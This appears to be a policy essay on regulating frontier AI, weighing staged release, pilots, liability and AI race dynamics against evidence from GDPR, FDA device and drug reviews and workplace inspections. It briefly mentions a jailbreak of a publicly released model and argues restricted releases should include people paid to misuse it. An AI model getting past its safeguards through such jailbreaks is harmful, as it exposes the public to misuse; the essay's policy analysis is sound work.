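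A limit that changes with the evidence resembles a regulatory sandbox. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, more than 50 regulators have adopted sandboxes since Britain's financial regulator introduced them in 2015. The limit in these models applies to every developer, but firms usually enter sandboxes by choice, so a voluntary sandbox will not restrain a developer who is confident enough to stay out.

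Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as evidence that developers sometimes limit a model's release to learn about its risks. However, trusted partners have little reason to attack a model's safeguards. The jailbreak that alarmed American officials in June affected the version that Anthropic had released to the public. A restricted release should therefore also include people whose job is to try to misuse the model.

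Economists have not settled whether governments should limit a technology's scale or make developers pay for the harm it causes. Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* finds that liability works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier version of the two-stage proposal, found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough, and favoured combining compulsory testing with liability. The 2026 version accepts that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two broadly agree on the risk, and courts can make developers pay. Liability works badly when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. A government could reasonably use liability for limited harms, such as a deleted database, and staged release where the harm could be catastrophic.

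### Odds that nobody can estimate

All these calculations start from a probability of harm, which nobody knows for AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a study of AI's most extreme risks in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differed by a factor of about 100.

An overseer can sometimes choose sensibly without estimating *p*. In the worked example, the reliable pilot is never more than 10 worse than the best choice, while a ban can be 20 worse if the technology is safe, and full release can be 100 worse if it is harmful. An overseer who wanted to avoid a very large mistake would therefore choose the pilot. If the pilot instead misses half of harmful cases, it can be 60 worse than the best choice, and a ban becomes the more cautious option.

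Koh and Sanguanmoo's limit partly answers this objection. It works however the developer learns, but the regulator still needs an initial estimate of the risk to set it. Under both approaches, the regulator also needs some idea of how large the gains and losses could be. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on regulating AI under deep uncertainty, argues that governments should start building the capacity to govern AI now, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about it. That capacity is a good investment under most of these models, because an overseer with better evidence can relax a mistaken restriction as well as tighten a weak one.

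### Harms at scale and benefits lost by delay

A pilot may miss harms that appear only when millions of people use a technology. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless at first but changes people's behaviour more broadly once it is widely used. Guerreiro and colleagues model this problem by making the chance that a test yields information depend on the share of the population tested. If only a test on the whole population is certain to be informative, the chance equals that share raised to a power between 0 and 1. A test on a tenth of the population would yield information 79% of the time if the power were 0.1, but only 32% of the time if it were 0.5. The model assumes that the regulator can tell when a test has yielded no information, which real overseers often cannot.

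Gans's model offers the better answer for reversible harms, which is to expand sooner, watch closely and be ready to withdraw. It is much less reassuring about harms that are both irreversible and invisible at small scale. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a test has no value if nobody can undo the initial release, because the results could not change anything. The regulator then has to either permit or forbid the release. Publishing an AI model's weights is irreversible in this way, but a developer can first offer the model through its own servers, where the developer can still shut it off, and publish the weights only after a successful pilot.

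Caution also means giving up some benefits when the technology turns out to be safe. In that case, the pilot in the example gives up 9 of a possible 20. If the technology stayed useful for ten periods instead of two, the pilot would still give up 9, but out of 100. Delay therefore takes the largest share of the benefits from products with short lives, and developers replace frontier models within months. A pilot that took half of a model's commercial life would waste much of the model's value, so overseers should keep pilots short and have their tests ready before the model arrives.

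Acemoglu and Lensman answer this objection by arguing that delay sacrifices relatively little when a technology is improving quickly and could do great damage. But they measure total output over a very long time, and a delay that matters little by that measure can still harm a patient who needs a new medicine this year. They also accept that faster adoption may be best if other rules can prevent misuse.

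*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers how to pace AI development when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. In the paper, a ceiling on risk leaves developers unsure when they may proceed, and a deadline leaves the public unsure how safe the technology will be by then. The paper also allows for safety research becoming more productive over time, in which case a later pause could achieve more than an early one. This is a reason not to use up political support for a pause before researchers know how they would use the time.

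### Rivals who do not wait

The models so far each assume a single regulator whose rules cover everyone, so none of them answers the objection that rivals will carry on. A national law can come close to this assumption by binding all the companies that sell in the country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that a race between states is much harder to stop, and warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

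ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) makes an economic case against acting alone, arguing that Western companies divert engineers and money into compliance while China's state-backed companies face no comparable burden at home and expand abroad. This argument is strong against many countries imposing different rules on the same companies, but weaker against one short pilot for a handful of frontier models, which would take far less of a company's time.

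How much a country gains by waiting alone depends on where the harm would occur. Suppose it pilots a technology while a foreign company releases the same technology at full scale. If the harm crosses borders, as a pandemic would, the country suffers the loss anyway, and its pilot only delays the benefits. If the harm occurs mainly where people use the technology, as with bad medical advice, the pilot still protects the country's citizens, provided the country also requires one for the foreign product.

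People who favour racing often see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing sacrifices safety, that its supporters may overestimate the prize, and that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to join in. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, go further and deny that the United States and China are in a race worth running. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries choosing between racing and a moratorium. In this model, a country that finishes second safely still receives 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so a smaller advantage gives both countries less reason to take extra risks to win.

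*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives the most direct answer to the problem of a rival that does not wait. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate below the firms' top speed. In one possible pattern, the firm that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. Its lead lets it pause without falling behind, and the rival does not push the frontier forward until it has caught up. Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period relies on a similar lead.

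When the two firms are level, both pause if their lead over safety research is small, but both race once it passes a certain threshold. This suggests that restraint is easier to arrange before that lead grows. Faster safety research alone does not guarantee restraint, because both firms can keep racing even when safety research advances almost as fast as they can.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises research by Fudenberg and Koh on a race of this kind. Racing can continue indefinitely if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to maintain, because a leader who cannot tell how close its rival is may be afraid to pause. This gives rivals a reason to let outsiders measure their internal models, since a government that can verify a competitor's position can make its own restrictions depend on that position.

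## What oversight has cost innovation, and what it has bought

To decide how strict to be, an overseer needs some idea of how much innovation and how much harm a rule will prevent. Most rules for frontier AI are too new for anyone to have measured their lasting effects, but other industries have longer records. The better studies of those industries compare firms affected by a rule with similar firms that were not. They suggest that some of the lost innovation results from features that officials could change without lowering safety, such as an abrupt size threshold or an unclear procedure.

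### A size threshold and a privacy law

French labour law becomes much more demanding once a firm has 50 employees. The firm must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. A firm just below 50 has less reason to innovate, because a successful invention might push it over the threshold. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) tested this with data on all French firms.

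Aghion and colleagues found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below the 50-employee threshold. Firms of different sizes differ in many ways, so the economists also looked at how firms responded when demand grew in their export markets for reasons outside their control. Firms usually innovated more, but those just below 50 employees responded much less. Putting these results into a model of the whole economy, the economists estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%, which would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

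The dip below the threshold is visible in the data, but the 5.7% estimate depends on the model. It also leaves out whatever workers gain from the councils and committees. The decline was limited to incremental patents, those that are seldom cited by later inventors or whose text contains little that is new. Firms with a big idea apparently thought it was worth crossing the threshold. This is only mildly reassuring for AI, because a labour law makes growth more expensive, while a safety review can block a radical product directly.

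The estimated loss of innovation from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is much larger and more disputed. The law took effect in May 2018 and covers any app that handles Europeans' personal data, however small its developer. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%.

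The apps that disappeared had accounted for only about 3% of use. The new apps that were never released matter more, because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues estimate from a model that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps. The share of new apps that asked for sensitive data fell from about 50% to 44%, though part of that decline had begun before the law.

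The study has no control group, because the law affected developers worldwide. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) offer another explanation for the disappearances. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support recent versions of Android, and it then began its first large removal of outdated apps. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in one day, over a month before the privacy law took effect. Apple, which had always removed old apps, saw no comparable drop in its store.

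Janßen and colleagues point out that 30% of apps that asked for sensitive data left Google's store within a quarter, against 16% of the others, and that the apps that left had received few updates. The privacy law could explain both patterns, but Google was also removing neglected apps and apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, which would have produced the same patterns. These removals are a weaker explanation for the fall in new apps, which also happened in Apple's store.

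A survey of 650 German developers gives more direct evidence. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law probably suppressed some useful apps, though fewer than the headline figures suggest. A rule that covered everyone who builds a product on an AI model could have a similar effect. The frontier laws in California and New York apply to far fewer companies, which can afford lawyers.

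### Medical devices

Medical devices are a closer parallel to frontier models, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve the riskiest ones before anyone can sell them. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern compared the first company to make each new kind of high-risk device with the companies that followed. Her data covered 847 approvals between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What’s the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). The first companies waited 7.2 months longer for approval, or 34%. By a rough calculation, that delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

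The novelty of a medical device had little to do with how long the FDA took to review it, even though officials might be expected to need more time to understand a new technology. Reviews became much shorter once the FDA published guidelines on what an application should contain and how officials would judge it. Stern (2014), an earlier version of the paper, put the reduction at about 40%. Some of the reduction may reflect experience, since officials are likely to write guidelines after they have handled a few applications. Companies short of money were 25% to 52% less common among the first makers of a type of device than among later ones, so an unclear procedure may leave new markets to large firms.

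The FDA sometimes relaxes its requirements for a type of device, and companies can rarely predict when. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares the affected types with similar ones whose rules stayed the same. When the FDA moved types such as soft contact lenses from its highest risk class to the middle one, patent filings and applications rose by 140% to 315%. The largest increases came from small firms with little experience of regulation. Lower costs may explain the increases. In an earlier survey of 204 mostly young companies, respondents put the average cost of getting a device through the FDA at $75 million in the highest class and $24 million in the middle one.

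Serious injuries and malfunctions did not rise significantly after these changes. When the FDA moved simpler products, such as ventilator tubing, from the middle class to the lowest, injuries and malfunctions declined, and medical procedures that used the products became 32% cheaper. Rogers attributes part of the safety improvement to lawsuits. Companies could previously defend themselves in court by showing that they had complied with the FDA's requirements, and they lost this defence when the FDA dropped those requirements. Safety improved most at large firms, which could not escape big damages by going bankrupt.

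All of these device types were well established, and Rogers warns that relaxing the rules while people are still discovering how a product fails can raise the risk. Each new frontier model may fail in ways the last one did not. The device evidence therefore supports relaxing particular duties as overseers learn which are unnecessary, but gives much less support to starting without them.

Strict testing also has benefits that patent counts don't measure. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared the EU and US markets for coronary stents, small tubes that hold arteries open. The US required more testing before sale, and doctors appear to have gained valuable information about stent quality from it. In the paper's model, the US level of strictness is close to the best one after allowing for delay and cost. This is compatible with Rogers's finding, since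 stents were risky and still improving, while contact lenses were already familiar.

### Safer workplaces without detectable job losses

The strongest evidence that oversight has benefits comes from California, where safety officials chose some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries, and the cost of compensating injured workers was 26% lower. Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress that the researchers had found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or business survival.

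A sample of 409 could miss a small effect on jobs, and the result is not direct evidence about innovation. The same researchers later studied a federal programme that, according to Arnold Ventures, inspects workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. They estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, again a reduction of about 9%. They also calculated that officials could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where a statistical model predicted the largest benefit. Targeting also worked better than random selection in Gujarat.

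These inspections cost businesses little, partly because a factory could keep running while the inspector walked around it, and the owner fixed any problems afterward. Having an inspector read a developer's logs while research continues would cost similarly little. A review that must finish before release is inherently more expensive, so it makes sense to reserve it for dangers that nobody could reverse after a release.

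### Decisions made just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress limited how long FDA reviews could delay drugs by setting deadlines, and it let the agency charge companies fees, which paid for more staff. The agency had six months to review the most important drugs and, from 1997, ten months for most others. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that officials approved many drugs just before the deadline and that these drugs later had more safety problems than other drugs. They originally estimated that the odds of a safety withdrawal were about five times as high for these drugs, with a margin of error from barely higher to more than 20 times as high.

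FDA officials disputed the study. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used a longer sample and again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may happen because officials facing a deadline neglect the last stage of the work, when they settle the warnings on the label and the plans for managing a drug's risks.

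In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reply that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis ignored other differences between the drugs. After they corrected both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. One such difference could be how hard each drug was to review. A drug with worrying trial results takes longer to review, which makes it more likely to reach the deadline. It is also more likely to cause problems later, even if nobody rushed the review.

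*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) avoids part of this problem by looking at dates unrelated to any particular drug. Regulators in several countries approve unusually many drugs in December, at the end of a month and before national holidays. About a fifth of approvals come in the December surge, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020). Drugs approved in these surges are associated with more hospital admissions, life-threatening incidents and deaths. This makes the original suspicion more credible but doesn't prove it either, because companies might still time their weaker applications to arrive late in the year.

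The American framework for frontier models gives officials up to 30 days for a review, far less than the FDA gets for its most urgent drugs. If AI testers behave like drug reviewers, they will finish most reviews in the last few days, with little time to discuss what the developer should fix. The agency could require test results by day 20 and keep the remaining ten days for that discussion. It could also record when each review ended, so researchers could check whether last-minute clearances led to more incidents.

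Staffing matters as much as the schedule. The FDA's deadlines came with money to hire reviewers, and the American testing centre has no such funding. A short deadline is most likely to produce careless reviews when several developers submit models to a small agency in the same week.

### The cost of AI oversight so far

Outsiders can measure two delays from the summer of 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached the general public 13 days after its restricted release. Some customers waited less. RANE reports that on 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations. Two episodes are too few to estimate reliably how such restrictions affect innovation. Even the companies' lost sales would be a poor guide, because many customers could use an older model or a competitor's in the meantime.

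A regular review would probably do less harm than an unexpected one of the same length. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months. If officials hold back only one model for 30 days, it loses a sixth of its time as the company's newest product. If they hold back every model for 30 days, each still gets its full six months, but customers always get it a month later. At the doubling time of 129 days, the length of tasks that agents can complete grows by about 17% in a month.

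The review could slow innovation much more if it also keeps the developer's own researchers from using the model. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites an Axios report that a company's employees would have only limited access to a model while officials examine it. If researchers need each model to build the next, a month without it delays every later model. A developer that produces two models a year could then lose up to two months of progress annually. Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period would deliberately slow research in much the same way. Officials who limit staff access should justify it as a restriction on research instead of counting it as part of a short delay in sales.

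Smaller developers complain more about secrecy than about delay. According to reports Nolan cites, the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to fall outside it. This spares their makers a review, but some fear that customers will prefer a closed model that seems to have government approval. Makers of open-weight models are also unsure whether they could volunteer for a review.

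For written rules, the best-known cost estimates concern the EU's AI Act and date from 2021, before legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models. For an average high-risk system that costs about €170,000 to develop, the European Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, predicted a total cost of €31 billion over five years and almost 20% less investment in AI. Much of the difference comes from how much AI each assumed the rules would affect. Both estimates are forecasts, and neither shows what the Act costs a frontier developer.

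California's frontier law has applied only since January 2026, and New York's incident reporting begins in January 2027, so no study can yet have measured their long-term effects on innovation. Much of the cost of complying with such laws is fixed, because large and small companies need roughly the same lawyers and safety staff to write and follow a framework. For example, a team of ten people costing $400,000 each a year would take 0.8% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for California's heaviest duties, but 8% at a company with $50 million.

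### Making a given level of safety cheaper

Fixed costs are the main argument for scaling duties to a company's size, and the device studies support it, since small firms gained most when the FDA relaxed its rules. The French evidence shows the drawback of imposing many duties at a single threshold. Legislators could spread them across several thresholds, for example by requiring a published safety framework at one level of research spending and outside testing at a higher one. They could also use a three-year average, so that a single good year does not trigger every duty at once. The total loss from a threshold would probably be smaller than in France, because few AI developers are near any of the proposed limits.

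The main objection to exempting small companies from paperwork is that they can also build dangerous models. A public institute could still check their models by offering free tests, which would be mandatory only for models that do well on a public test of hacking ability. This would put little burden on developers, but the institute would need enough staff to respond quickly, and the approach would miss dangers that the public test does not measure.

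Time limits can save money without weakening a review if they apply to the steps when nobody is assessing the product. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* cites an industry survey in which certification under the EU's medical device rules took a median of about 19 to 22 months. A substantial share of that time goes on steps before the review begins and on issuing the certificate afterwards. The companies surveyed chose to take part, and some of the survey's figures are inconsistent. Better data should follow from 2028, when certification bodies will have to publish their median times.

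An AI overseer could set separate time limits for accepting a submission, testing the model and issuing a decision. The limits for accepting a submission and issuing a decision could be a few days each. The risk of a rushed decision comes mainly from the limit on testing, so officials should be able to extend that limit once if they give written reasons. Developers may reasonably worry that extensions will become routine. Publishing how often officials use them would show whether this had happened.

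Clear standards for first movers have the best evidence behind them, because Stern found a large reduction in delay that had little to do with how new the technology was. Frontier developers are first movers almost every time they release a model. Stern's result concerns procedure, so it can apply even though nobody can write a standard for an ability that does not exist yet. Officials can publish which documents to submit, what kind of access testers need, who makes the decision and what happens after a bad result, while keeping the test questions secret. The American framework does poorly by this measure because, according to Nolan, an assortment of officials will run the reviews instead of a single agency.

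A regulatory sandbox gives first movers direct contact with a regulator as well as written guidance. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues studied the sandbox that Britain's financial regulator opened to new firms in batches. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital afterwards than comparable firms that did not, and their chance of raising any capital rose by half. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents. But the regulator chose which firms to admit, and it may have seen promise in some that the researchers' comparison could not detect. The study also did not measure whether customers were safer. An AI sandbox would probably most help start-ups that struggle to convince investors, since the leading developers can already raise enormous sums.

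Protecting companies that disclose problems early could make oversight cheaper, because officials would have less need to search for those problems themselves. The aviation scheme is the best precedent, but it has never had a controlled trial, so nobody knows how many of its reports depend on the promise of immunity. Critics can fairly argue that a company may take less care if it has less to fear from its mistakes. The device evidence supports them, since large manufacturers made their products safer after losing a legal defence.

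The law should protect the report without excusing the harm. Similarly, in the EU AI Act's sandboxes, a company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to other people. American legislators would need to be equally careful about what a successful review means in court. If a developer could use government clearance as a defence against claims from people its model later harmed, the review would remove one of its reasons for caution.
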